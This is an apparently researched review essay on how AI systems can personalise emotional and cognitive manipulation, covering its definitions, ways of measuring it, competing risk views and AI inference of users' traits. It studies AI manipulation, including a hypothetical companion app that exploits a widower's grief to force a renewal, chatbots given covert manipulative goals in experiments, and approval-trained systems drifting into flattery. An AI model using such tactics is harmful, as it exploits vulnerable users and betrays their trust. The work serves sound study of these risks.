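# Personalised emotional and cognitive manipulation by AI systems, and why it is hard to contain

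## What manipulation is, and what it means to personalise it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reply in text to what people type. People ask them for advice about money, health and politics, and some use companion apps, which are chatbots that offer an ongoing friendship or romance. In these conversations, people disclose a good deal about themselves. Personalised manipulation uses this knowledge to steer a person by exploiting their particular weaknesses. The target is the person the manipulation is aimed at. The operator is whoever builds, trains, deploys or directs the system, whether a company, a state, a campaign or an individual.

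Companies profiled people for this purpose before chatbots were common. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two cases. In 2016 Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm that targeted narrow groups of voters, claimed to write advertisements for particular personality traits, which it estimated from online quizzes and social media use. In 2017 an Australian newspaper described internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements. Chatbots can also learn about people through conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that a language model can ask its user questions, store the answers and use them in what it writes next.

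### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does, whether honestly or dishonestly. Some philosophers reserve the word for honest argument, but most research on AI uses it broadly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, also uses it broadly, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the quality of the target's decision.

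Both honest advice and manipulation can involve emotion. A person who weighs how a move abroad will feel is deliberating well, and an honest adviser may raise the point. El-Sayed and colleagues, using a scheme from the ethicist Blumenthal-Barby, distinguish two ways to manipulate through emotion. Manipulation can bypass reason by working outside the target's awareness, or counter reason by stirring a fear or desire that the target consciously feels but that pulls against his own judgement.

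Deception is a form of manipulation that works by planting a false belief. Coercion differs from manipulation because it changes the target's options rather than how he chooses between them. It leaves him with a single acceptable option, usually by threat, and his reasoning still works as it should. A man threatened by a robber hands over his wallet because that is the sensible thing to do.

People freely mix rational persuasion and manipulation in ordinary conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames a client about her body.

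They also separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the target ends up believing or doing. Honest argument can cause it: a system might give someone good reasons to eat better, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Process harm lies in the way the influence worked, whatever came of it, and on their account manipulation always does some. Part of their case for concentrating on process is practical. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight, so a developer cannot easily list the harmful outcomes in advance, but can look for the manipulative methods. (European law, by contrast, forbids manipulation only where significant harm results or is likely.)

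It is less settled whether the process harm always amounts to a loss of autonomy. Susser and colleagues hold that hidden influence takes away a person's authorship of their own choices. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy must provide evidence of it.

### Where the definitions disagree

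*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest attempt to apply the philosophers' definitions to machines. It sorts the proposals by four marks: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises its reward, the number that training makes it increase, such as user approval, sales or time spent. None of the four is simple. A system may never act on an incentive that it has. Harm needs a baseline, an account of how the person would have changed had the system never existed, and people disagree about which changes count as harmful. The sharpest disputes concern covertness and intent.

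Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice if he tried. This explains why people who find out afterwards feel tricked, and it clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly. Carroll and colleagues lean towards the same view, arguing that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows about it and does not agree is being coerced.

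Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they can work even when the victim recognises them. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) discusses a father who dislikes his daughter's plan to visit New York and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing and cancels anyway. Klenk adds an online case, in which a marketing expert nearing thirty keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She understands how they reached her but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues answer that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, so strictly speaking it is only attempted manipulation. Klenk replies that this makes the status of the act depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's vanity would stop being a manipulator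 once the buyer caught on. Their answer would also suggest that the way to prevent manipulation is to train the public to spot it, which shifts the burden onto victims.

Klenk seems right that manipulation need not be hidden. A companion app may plead openly with a lonely user to stay, and a definition that required secrecy would miss much of what worries people about such products. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) take a sensible middle position in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They argue that secrecy is a useful warning sign, because more secrecy will on average mean more manipulation, but that a regulator who relies on it will miss emotional tactics such as guilt trips.

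Klenk's own proposal is that A manipulates B when A wants B to do something, picks a method to bring it about, and does not care whether the method shows B any reasons for doing it. He first called such influence "careless" but now speaks of indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" suggested someone lazy, when many manipulators scheme with great care.

Whether manipulation requires intent is the other hard question. Older definitions assume that a manipulator intends to manipulate, and it is unclear what would count as intent in a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the problem with an algorithm that tries many versions of a web page and keeps whichever makes people buy or stay. The algorithm may well settle on a version that we would call manipulative if a designer had chosen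 it. One could respond that manipulation does not require intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designer for taking too little care.

Carroll and colleagues try to keep intent as a condition of manipulation by redefining it. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They concede that no agreed test for this exists, because language models contain no readable list of their expectations and goals. But they are reluctant to drop intent, because a system that used a harmful trick once, at random, would then count as a manipulator. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* excludes that case with a weaker condition: the influence must be non-accidental, which can be established from what the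 system optimises for. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists what a court might consider instead, including the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention and the foreseeable effects.

Jones and Bergen offer probably the most usable test for experiments. They use "strategic deception" only for a system that can produce true statements but selectively produces misleading ones when an instruction or reward favours them. An experimenter can check this by changing the instruction and seeing whether the behaviour changes, without having to determine what the system wants.

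There is less dispute that true statements can manipulate. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tries to keep a friend off a flight by telling him about real, recent plane crashes. In a milder case, some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Checking a chatbot's sentences for accuracy will therefore catch deception but miss other manipulation.

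No definition of manipulation is generally accepted, and some philosophers think none can be. A serviceable definition for studying AI systems is that manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness in how they decide, instead of giving reasons they can inspect. The philosopher Joel Rudinow gave a similar definition in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that either-or definitions like this don't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. But this definition doesn't require secrecy or bad intent, and it focuses on the mechanism, which researchers can observe. Intent still matters to the separate question of whom to blame.

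### What a profile holds, and how a system uses it

A profile is what a system knows or infers about a target's traits, beliefs, emotional state and vulnerabilities. It can be divided into an emotional part, which covers mood, loneliness, fears and attachments, and a cognitive part, which covers beliefs, values, biases and style of reasoning, such as whether someone trusts statistics or stories. A political conviction may last for decades, so an old record of it is still useful, but a bad mood may pass within hours, so a system has to detect it quickly to exploit it. Neuroticism, a lasting tendency to worry, doesn't fit neatly into either part because it is a stable trait that predicts passing emotions. El-Sayed and colleagues mention the possibility that a system could identify highly neurotic people and send them frightening messages.

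Susser and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, such as the bias towards the first number mentioned in a negotiation, from those specific to one person, such as their fears, hopes and money troubles. A manipulator needs a profile of the target to exploit the second kind, but not the first.

A system can use a profile in two ways. Tailoring means choosing the content or tone of a message to fit the profile, which can be done even in a letter. Adaptation means changing the approach during a conversation in response to how the target reacts, such as by dropping an argument that annoyed him. A system can adapt without having a profile at the start, because it can build one during the conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues think conversational AI poses a new kind of risk because it can respond to the target in this way, and because long interactions let it influence him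 in steps too small to notice.

Personalisation is not manipulation by itself. Someone with a history of burnout deserves to hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to people with that history, and a good doctor talks differently to different patients. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation, but they worry that it can make manipulative tactics more effective, as when a system uses fear on someone prone to anxiety.

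### One subscription, three messages

In a hypothetical case, a man whose wife died in the spring has talked to a companion app most evenings since. His subscription ends on Friday, and the operator has trained the system using renewals as the reward.

An honest message would tell him the price, what he has used the app for, what he would lose by leaving and how to save his old conversations first. It could also be tailored to him. If he mostly uses the app when he cannot sleep, the message might say so and mention that a cheaper plan covers those hours. He can check each of these reasons and decide that they are not good enough.

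A generic pressure message would show him a countdown to midnight on Thursday, a discount about to expire and a line saying that most members renew. Every user gets the same text. It plays on the common tendencies to fear a loss more than we value an equal gain and to do what others do. If the discount will be back next week, the message is also deceptive.

The message tailored to his grief uses what he has confided. He talks about his wife late at night, and he has said more than once that he was not in the room when she died. So the message arrives at eleven at night and says that on Friday the app will lose every story he has told about her, and that he will not get to say goodbye this time either. If he answers that he might ring his daughter more often instead, the system adapts by replying that his daughter is grieving too and may not have room for his sadness.

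The competing definitions disagree about the grief message. Everything in it may be true, if the operator does delete old accounts. The man may see that the app wants his money, so the influence is not hidden. Perhaps no employee wrote or foresaw the line about saying goodbye, and the system learned in training that such sentences bring renewals. If manipulation strictly requires covertness or intent, nobody has manipulated him. Klenk asks instead whether the system would have produced the line even if it showed the man no reason to renew. It would have, because its training rewarded only renewals, so by that standard he was manipulated. The line also exploits a weakness in how he decides, which he had told the system about. He may even be better off for renewing, if the evening talks help him. On the account of El-Sayed and colleagues, he would then avoid the outcome harm but still suffer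 the process harm.

### How researchers measure the effect

The grief message is crueller than the countdown but not necessarily more effective, and intuition is a poor guide to which works better. Suppose 700 of 1,000 widowers renew after receiving the grief message. Many would have renewed anyway. To measure the message's effect, an experimenter has to divide similar people into groups by chance (random assignment) and withhold the message from one of them, the control group. If 640 of 1,000 people in the control group renew, the message raised the renewal rate by six percentage points, from 64 to 70 per cent. To measure beliefs, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100, where each step is one percentage point. If average agreement rises from 50 to 60 among people who talked to a chatbot and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the chatbot's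 effect is eight points.

Comparing people who received a tailored message with a control group that received no message measures the effect of the whole message. To isolate the effect of the tailoring, the control group needs to receive a message of the same kind that is either generic or tailored to someone else.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the method in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards that also favoured one side. One group's chatbot was instructed to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative tactics. Another group's chatbot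 had the covert goal but not the tactics, and was told not to deceive. Afterwards, all participants rated their belief again and took two behavioural tests, which asked them to commit first in principle and then with money.

The tests of behaviour matter because a participant can move an attitude rating from 50 to 60 and do nothing differently the next day.

Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much participants changed their minds. A developer therefore cannot infer a system's influence by counting the guilt trips in its transcripts. Nor can a developer infer manipulation from a change of mind, since the participant may have responded to the honest parts of the conversation. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their result "persuasive" efficacy. Some tests use simulated users because they are cheap, but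 the results are informative only to the extent that those users behave like real people.

Lasting change is also hard to show. A rating taken straight after a conversation measures only immediate change, so researchers must question the same people in both groups again weeks later and hope that those who drop out do not differ from those who stay.

Experimenters also may not inflict real harm on participants, a limit that better design cannot remove. Akbulut and colleagues accept this rule, so they measure small, low-stakes changes as a stand-in for serious ones. A trial of the grief message on recent widowers would break this rule.

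## Four views of how dangerous it is

Nobody may test serious manipulation on real victims, so people must judge the danger from indirect evidence, and they disagree widely. Some believe that states and large technology companies can already steer what people think. Others expect the danger to grow as people spend more time with chatbots they trust. Critics of the industry argue that the ordinary pursuit of sales and attention will produce manipulation even if nobody wants it. Several researchers on media and politics think most of these fears are exaggerated.

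### The capability already exists

The boldest claim comes from a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk and human reasoning. trevor (2023), in *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, argues that governments and companies need no future breakthrough to manipulate people on a large scale, because social media has already given them the means. His case has four premises:

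- Large platforms have enough data. They can record how billions of people slow down or speed up as they scroll past each post, and sensors in phones and laptops could add eye movements, facial expressions and heart rate. A difference of a few milliseconds tells an observer nothing about one person on one occasion, but it may form part of a pattern over billions of hours.
- Automated trial and error can discover what moves people, even if nobody understands why it works.
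- Human minds have weaknesses that such a search would find.
- Governments and companies have strong reasons to use these methods and to hide that they do.

The trial and error would come from multi-armed bandit algorithms, which mostly show whatever has worked best so far and occasionally test something new. If such an algorithm scores success by whether users come back the next day, it will find posts that bring them back. The example trevor gives is a post telling unhappy social media users that their feeds show them more of whatever they click on, so they should click on better things. He thinks readers come away believing that they were in control all along, and that people who distrust social media simply used it badly. Nobody at the platform would have to intend this. Even an algorithm from the late 2000s could have found that people who saw the post returned more often.

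He also believes that platforms can work out how a person's beliefs depend on one another, using a method he takes from Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong author. For example, distrust of drug companies and fear of needles might be unrelated in the general population but both more common among people who refuse a vaccine. If the refusers who don't mind needles are also especially likely to distrust the companies, the natural explanation is that distrust and fear each lead to refusal. An operator who wants to change the refusal rate can then work on whichever is easier to shift. Davis calls the technique a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for true and false conclusions. It is also fallible, since an unmeasured factor may be driving the beliefs.

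As an example of a weakness, trevor describes what he calls a clown attack. An operator makes foolish or disreputable people an idea's most visible supporters, and everyone else avoids the idea to protect their own standing.

trevor puts a number on his belief. He is 95 per cent confident that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies used methods of roughly this kind to steer opinion about Covid or the war in Ukraine. He would be wrong, he says, if governments proved too incompetent to notice the opportunity, or if corrupted data and messy software defeated the engineers. A reader asked whether the Twitter Files, internal company documents that journalists began publishing in late 2022, had already settled the matter. trevor said no. As far as he knew, they mostly showed officials quietly encouraging censorship, and if that was all that had happened, his model was false. It is to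 his credit that he says what would prove him wrong. But the prediction is hard to check, because a leak could confirm a secret programme while the absence of leaks would prove little.

LessWrong readers complained about the lack of evidence, mostly in response to a longer post by trevor on clown attacks. One found no new arguments in it and no outline of how the claims might be proved, and pointed out that trevor had ignored a large literature on mass movements and group psychology. trevor replied that evidence of any particular technique is hard to find, but that the process that would produce such techniques is easier to study. Another reader rejected the comparison with hacking, arguing that a flaw in an operating system can give an attacker complete control, whereas a flaw in human appetite, such as our taste for junk food, might make us eat 5 per cent more. Someone else asked why companies'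 advertisements and recommendations are so often badly targeted if companies can steer people so precisely. trevor answered that companies hold back because users leave platforms when the advertisements make them feel that their minds are being read. That may be true of some companies, but it means that he can explain poor targeting as easily as good targeting.

The readers make the stronger case in this exchange. trevor gives good reasons to think that states and companies would want such power, and some reason to think that they could build it. He acknowledges that his detailed cases, such as intelligence agencies using social media feeds to demoralise antiwar bloggers, are hypothetical. His data also don't fully support his conclusion, because scrolling records show what holds a person's attention much more clearly than what that person believes.

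Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, makes a more modest version of the claim. He describes software agents that study someone's social media activity, identify their vulnerabilities, and write messages with the right tone and timing. Criminals can use such agents to extract money, and he thinks the same systems can influence whom people trust and how they vote.

### The danger comes with time and trust

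Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, took a different view at the end of 2021 that drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She saw little evidence that anyone had found a quick way to change many people's minds, and doubted that many existed. But friends and partners probably influence us a lot, and they have far more time with us than any campaigner. An operator cannot employ a charming companion for every voter or customer. AI removes that limit, so it might have a large effect on opinion even if it never became more persuasive than a human.

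Her argument also requires that somebody will pay for such systems and that training can make them persuasive. For funding, she pointed to the entertainment industry, which wants attractive and realistic characters, and to digital advertising, on which companies spent about $400 billion in 2020. By her rough calculation, an operator with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a system and then report their opinions, which would buy five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. Persuasion suits machine learning because the results come back quickly, whereas a system learning to run a business might wait months for feedback on a decision. A system could also succeed without permanently changing a target's mind in one conversation, if it became the adviser he trusts most and brought him back before the effect wore off.

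Barnes defined three levels of ability and gave each a probability:

- *Highly competent persuasion* (15 per cent). Someone warns an ordinary person that he is about to talk to an AI, that it can produce convincing fake videos and images, and that it may be lying to him. He then talks to it for as long as he likes. Afterwards there is about an even chance that he trusts it more than his other sources of information, and that he still does so over the next few days.
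- *Companion bot* (30 per cent). The operator tailors a character to one individual, who can talk to it freely. After some months there is about an even chance that he has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. It influences his opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and the operator fully controls which opinions it expresses.
- *Assistant bot* (30 per cent). The system reliably gives a person correct and useful information on everyday matters that he can check. For that reason there is about an even chance that he comes to prefer its advice to his friends' on matters that he cannot check. He lets it filter much of what he reads, and he finds it hard to switch to another product.

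The percentages, which she called "very made-up", are her estimates of the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI systems could plan over long periods. She assumed about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI. She added the time limit because she expected systems that could plan over long periods to pose larger dangers.

Some of this now looks dated. In 2021 Barnes could find no effective, scalable way to change political beliefs through very short interactions. Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that conversations with the models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

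The assistant bot also partly exists. Many people now ask chatbots medical, financial and personal questions, so 30 per cent looks too low for that part of the definition. The estimate for the companion bot also looks too low, though less clearly. Companion apps exist and some users become attached to them, but nobody has shown that half of the people given one would bond with it, or would adopt its opinions as they might a partner's. Highly competent persuasion remains hypothetical, because moving people some way along a scale of agreement is far from making half of them trust a chatbot above everything else, even after a warning.

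Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that tools for persuasion might become powerful before anyone built general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, he listed six kinds: software that analyses audiences for campaigners, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, coaches, drugs that make people suggestible, and specially designed inputs that make a target agree to a request. A coach reads the earlier conversation and tells a human what to say to the target next. Kokotajlo presumed the designed inputs would fail against humans but thought they might work against AI systems, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something succeeds.

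Kokotajlo's case about timing starts from the claim that persuasion does not require general intelligence. Weak versions of most of these tools already existed, and the data and language models they depended on were improving quickly. A human persuader gets few chances to refine a complicated strategy on one kind of person, but a system with records of millions of conversations could learn which sequence of remarks works on people like the target. It could also learn from each result almost at once, while past propagandists had to rely on slow and unreliable signs of success. Even a coaching tool that made requests just 30 per cent more likely to succeed would greatly help any political or religious movement, and Kokotajlo expected movements to use such tools on their own members as well as on outsiders.

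Kokotajlo also suggested that the printing press and radio had each made persuasion more powerful. That argument is weaker, since he admitted that defences improve too and that it is unclear which side has gained over time. But he wrote before it was clear that chatbots would become good at conversation, and they soon did.

Kokotajlo expected slow improvement and a modest decline in society's ability to reason about its problems. He gave a 5 per cent chance that this would matter more than alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Barnes thought the danger from persuasion was perhaps ten times smaller than the danger from alignment failures. Neither predicted mass mind control. Their more worrying scenarios depend on how months of daily conversation with an AI affect a person's opinions, and neither had evidence about that.

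### Commercial incentives are enough

A state at war has an obvious motive to manipulate people, but a company selling subscriptions may end up with a manipulative product without planning to. This argument depends on four premises. The company earns more when users stay, buy or renew. Exploiting a user's weakness sometimes achieves this better than giving honest reasons. The company trains or adjusts its system to do more of whatever increases retention and sales. Outsiders, who might object, do not see the conversations.

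Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) illustrates the worry with an imaginary nurse who has told her employer's AI platform that she is burnt out, sleeps badly and is short of money after a divorce. Her hospital needs staff and offers her extra shifts at a reduced rate calculated by licensed software. She asks the chatbot whether to accept. It has enough information about her to find the argument that would persuade her either way, and she cannot tell whether it is serving her or the hospital. In another example, a chatbot remarks that the user has averaged 5.4 hours of sleep, connects this with a partner's return to work, and offers to use a gap in the user's diary to book an appointment about a new sleeping pill. Some users might find this thoughtful, while others might find it intrusive.

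As Barnes explained, this can happen by accident. A company can easily ask users whether an answer convinced them, but it may have to pay an expert to learn whether the answer was correct. A system that learns mainly from users' reactions will therefore tend to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. trevor's bandit algorithm works in much the same way when its score is the number of people who return.

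A chatbot may be dangerous even if it persuades no better than an ordinary salesman, because it can be available at any hour, talk to every customer at once and remember what each has confided. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a review of 121 randomised trials which concluded that AI models are as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour, and a later review of eight studies which found no significant difference overall.

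Daily Maverick overstates the case. It reports that personalised AI content is 65 per cent more persuasive than messages from humans or non-personalised AI, but The Decoder reports effects of less than one percentage point for each of the three personalisation methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. Daily Maverick also describes chatbot conversations as beyond all monitoring, but the company that runs the chatbot can often see them, even though journalists and regulators usually cannot.

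Incentives can also favour honesty. Users may cancel when they feel cheated, and a high renewal rate may mean that the product helps people. Experiments are needed to show whether training on commercial rewards teaches a system to manipulate. Still, this argument for concern assumes less than the others, since it requires neither a secret programme nor exceptional skill. It gives reason to expect that many people will make worse decisions about money, health and time, but not that anyone will gain control over what a population believes.

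### The fear is overstated

Sceptics argue that if our ancestors had believed whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them constantly, and listening would have done them more harm than good. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who considered who was speaking, what the speaker wanted, and whether the claim fitted what they already knew. Cognitive scientists call this checking epistemic vigilance. It is a reason to expect that untrusted sources have few easy ways to manipulate us, since our ancestors' rivals would have found and used them long ago. Deliberate attempts to develop methods of manipulation have also had disappointing results. Barnes, who accepts the evolutionary argument, mentions MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, though she suspects that the agency did not run it very well.

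Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that false information is already plentiful, and that most people see little of it because they do not look for it. The small group who consume a lot tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, so more convincing AI-generated fakes would mainly reach people who already wanted them. The three researchers also expect tailored messages to add little, partly because studies of tailored political advertising had found small and inconsistent effects.

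*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects evidence that people are hard to persuade. A review covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants found that people are good at telling false news from true, and that they err more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Experiments show that people give their own intuitions more weight than what others tell them, even when they have no reason to think themselves better informed. Repetition makes claims more believable in the laboratory, but the effect disappears when people distrust the source. One campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with very little effect.

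The other obstacle is getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people to listen at all the hard part.

Past false alarms also support the sceptics' case. Before the 2024 elections, prominent commentators warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" in which AI-made fakes would mislead voters on a huge scale. Simon and Altay conclude that this did not happen, and that politicians' own lies mattered far more. They see a familiar cycle in which the public and institutions overreact to each new technology. Such alarms spread partly because people tend to think others are more gullible than themselves. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* agrees that society probably overestimated the effect of online misinformation, but warns that AI could still change the situation. That warning is reasonable,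 because a false alarm about fake videos in one election year is weak evidence about AI companions that people talk to every night.

Sceptics have shifted their position as the technology has improved. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier objected that language models held no direct information about their users, but many chatbots now keep records of past conversations. The three researchers also set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them falsehoods. They called it entirely speculative, so their paper does not answer the argument from time and trust. By September 2026 Simon accepted that AI systems can persuade people in experiments. He cited a result that would have surprised him five years earlier, in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at persuading people to give money. He still doubts that this will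 make as much difference in ordinary life as some people claim.

The evolutionary argument is convincing about strangers but much less so about trusted advisers. Simon and Altay themselves observe that people accept surprising scientific claims, such as how the continents formed, because scientists have proved competent and reliable. A chatbot that has given someone good answers about recipes and tax forms for a year has earned trust in much the same way. The cues people use to judge a speaker may also mislead them here. A human stranger has to make an effort to explain something fluently and patiently while seeming to want nothing in return, so the listener learns something about him. A language model can produce the same impression almost effortlessly. Advertisers and propagandists must compete for attention, whereas users of a companion app open it themselves.

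### The facts that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate. trevor's case depends on how accurately a system can infer beliefs and moods from traces such as scrolling speed and eye movements. Barnes's case depends much less on such inference, because people tell AI companions and assistants about themselves directly.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that using a profile to tailor a message made it only slightly more effective. This counts against trevor's expectation that precise targeting will be powerful. It is less of a problem for Barnes, whose argument relies more on long acquaintance than on tailored messages. But the researchers tested political arguments. A lonely or grieving person might respond quite differently to a message about his loneliness or loss. He might also trust a companion app's recommendation of a medicine or a candidate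 because he is fond of the app, in which case being wary of strangers would not protect him much.

The commercial argument depends on the effect of training. A system trained to increase renewals could learn to exploit its users without being instructed to, or it could learn mostly to be useful. It could also do both, exploiting some users and helping others.

Both sceptics and worriers need to know how much of an effect remains after people leave an experiment. More than a third of the change in opinion lasted a month, which counts against the view that persuasion always fades quickly. But the researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot, and they measured opinions, not votes or spending.

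## Whether AI can read a person's traits, beliefs and emotions

The simplest way for a system to learn about someone is to let them talk. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories, totalling about 1.24 million messages, from more than a thousand paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged personal information in 34.5 per cent of the messages. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, and nearly 12 per cent revealed something about the user's mood, personality or state of mind. Only 1.5 per cent revealed political views. Half of the users disclosed something personal within the first 14 per cent of their history.

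People's explicit statements are the most accurate part of a profile, but they are incomplete because people leave out whatever they do not need help with. A system can also misread what they include. It may take a first-person sentence from a riddle the user wants solved as a fact about the user, or infer an anxiety disorder from a description of fear alone.

### What a system can infer from writing

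A system can also work out things the user never mentions. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text, even after software had removed identifying details. The researchers also warned that a chatbot could draw out such information with harmless-looking questions.

Zaman and Garimella tested this on users' chat histories. They removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. For comparison, the table also gives the scores for always guessing the most common group and for a simpler statistical model.

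| Attribute | Commonest group | Simpler model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model did best on country, which is also the easiest trait to guess, since a user who writes in Portuguese is probably from Brazil. It barely beat the simpler method on age. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, young or Western, so it failed to identify half of the women and half of the Pakistanis, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. An operator who relied on these profiles would often tailor messages to the wrong sort of person.

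Personality is harder to check because nobody can look it up. Psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers calculate the correlation between the questionnaire scores and the model's guesses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the last 200 Facebook updates of 1,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.29. Earlier models built for the task had reached 0.37. Facebook friends who filled in a short questionnaire about the user reached 0.30, but friends' ratings were available for only 68 people.

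Later results vary a good deal. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews about stressful events and never got a correlation above 0.27. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had more success with video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. Their models' ratings matched people's self-ratings at least as closely as published benchmarks, including how closely acquaintances' ratings usually match them. The University of Michigan opened its press release about this work, *Say what's on your mind*, by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends, but acknowledged further down that the researchers did not test AI against friends or family.

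Extra training can make a large difference. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used the same stress interviews. Asking GPT-5 mini for scores still worked poorly, but when GPT-4.1 mini was trained on interviews paired with questionnaire results, the better of two runs reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. These figures need some caution because the test set contained only about a hundred people. The interviews also came from five groups, including firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, who answered different questions, so the model may partly have learned to identify a person's group and predict that group's typical score. Still, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in a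 large sample, with prompting an untrained model doing worst. An operator who gets a few hundred users to take a personality quiz can probably use the results to train a model that does better than a chatbot simply asked for scores.

Most people don't use chatbots to give interviews about their lives, so logs of everyday use are a fairer test. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, obtained 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat chance "in multiple cases", though apparently not in all. It did particularly well on extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, with accuracy 44 per cent above the baseline in relative terms. If guessing is right a third of the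 time, that means an accuracy of about 48 per cent. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives the best accuracy as 61 per cent and reports that longer histories helped.

A chatbot can steer a conversation to learn about a user's personality. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) describes a chatbot whose guesses had an average correlation of 0.44 with questionnaire scores when it was instructed to draw out the user's personality, but only 0.22 in a more natural conversation. An operator who controls the chatbot's questions therefore has an advantage over someone who only obtains the transcripts.

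### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

An untrained model or a Facebook friend achieves a correlation of roughly 0.3. At that level, an operator learns very little about any one person, because the inferred scores account for 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the differences between people. If a system infers that a woman is more neurotic than average, and scores follow the usual bell curve, there is about a 60 per cent chance that her questionnaire score would also be above average, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

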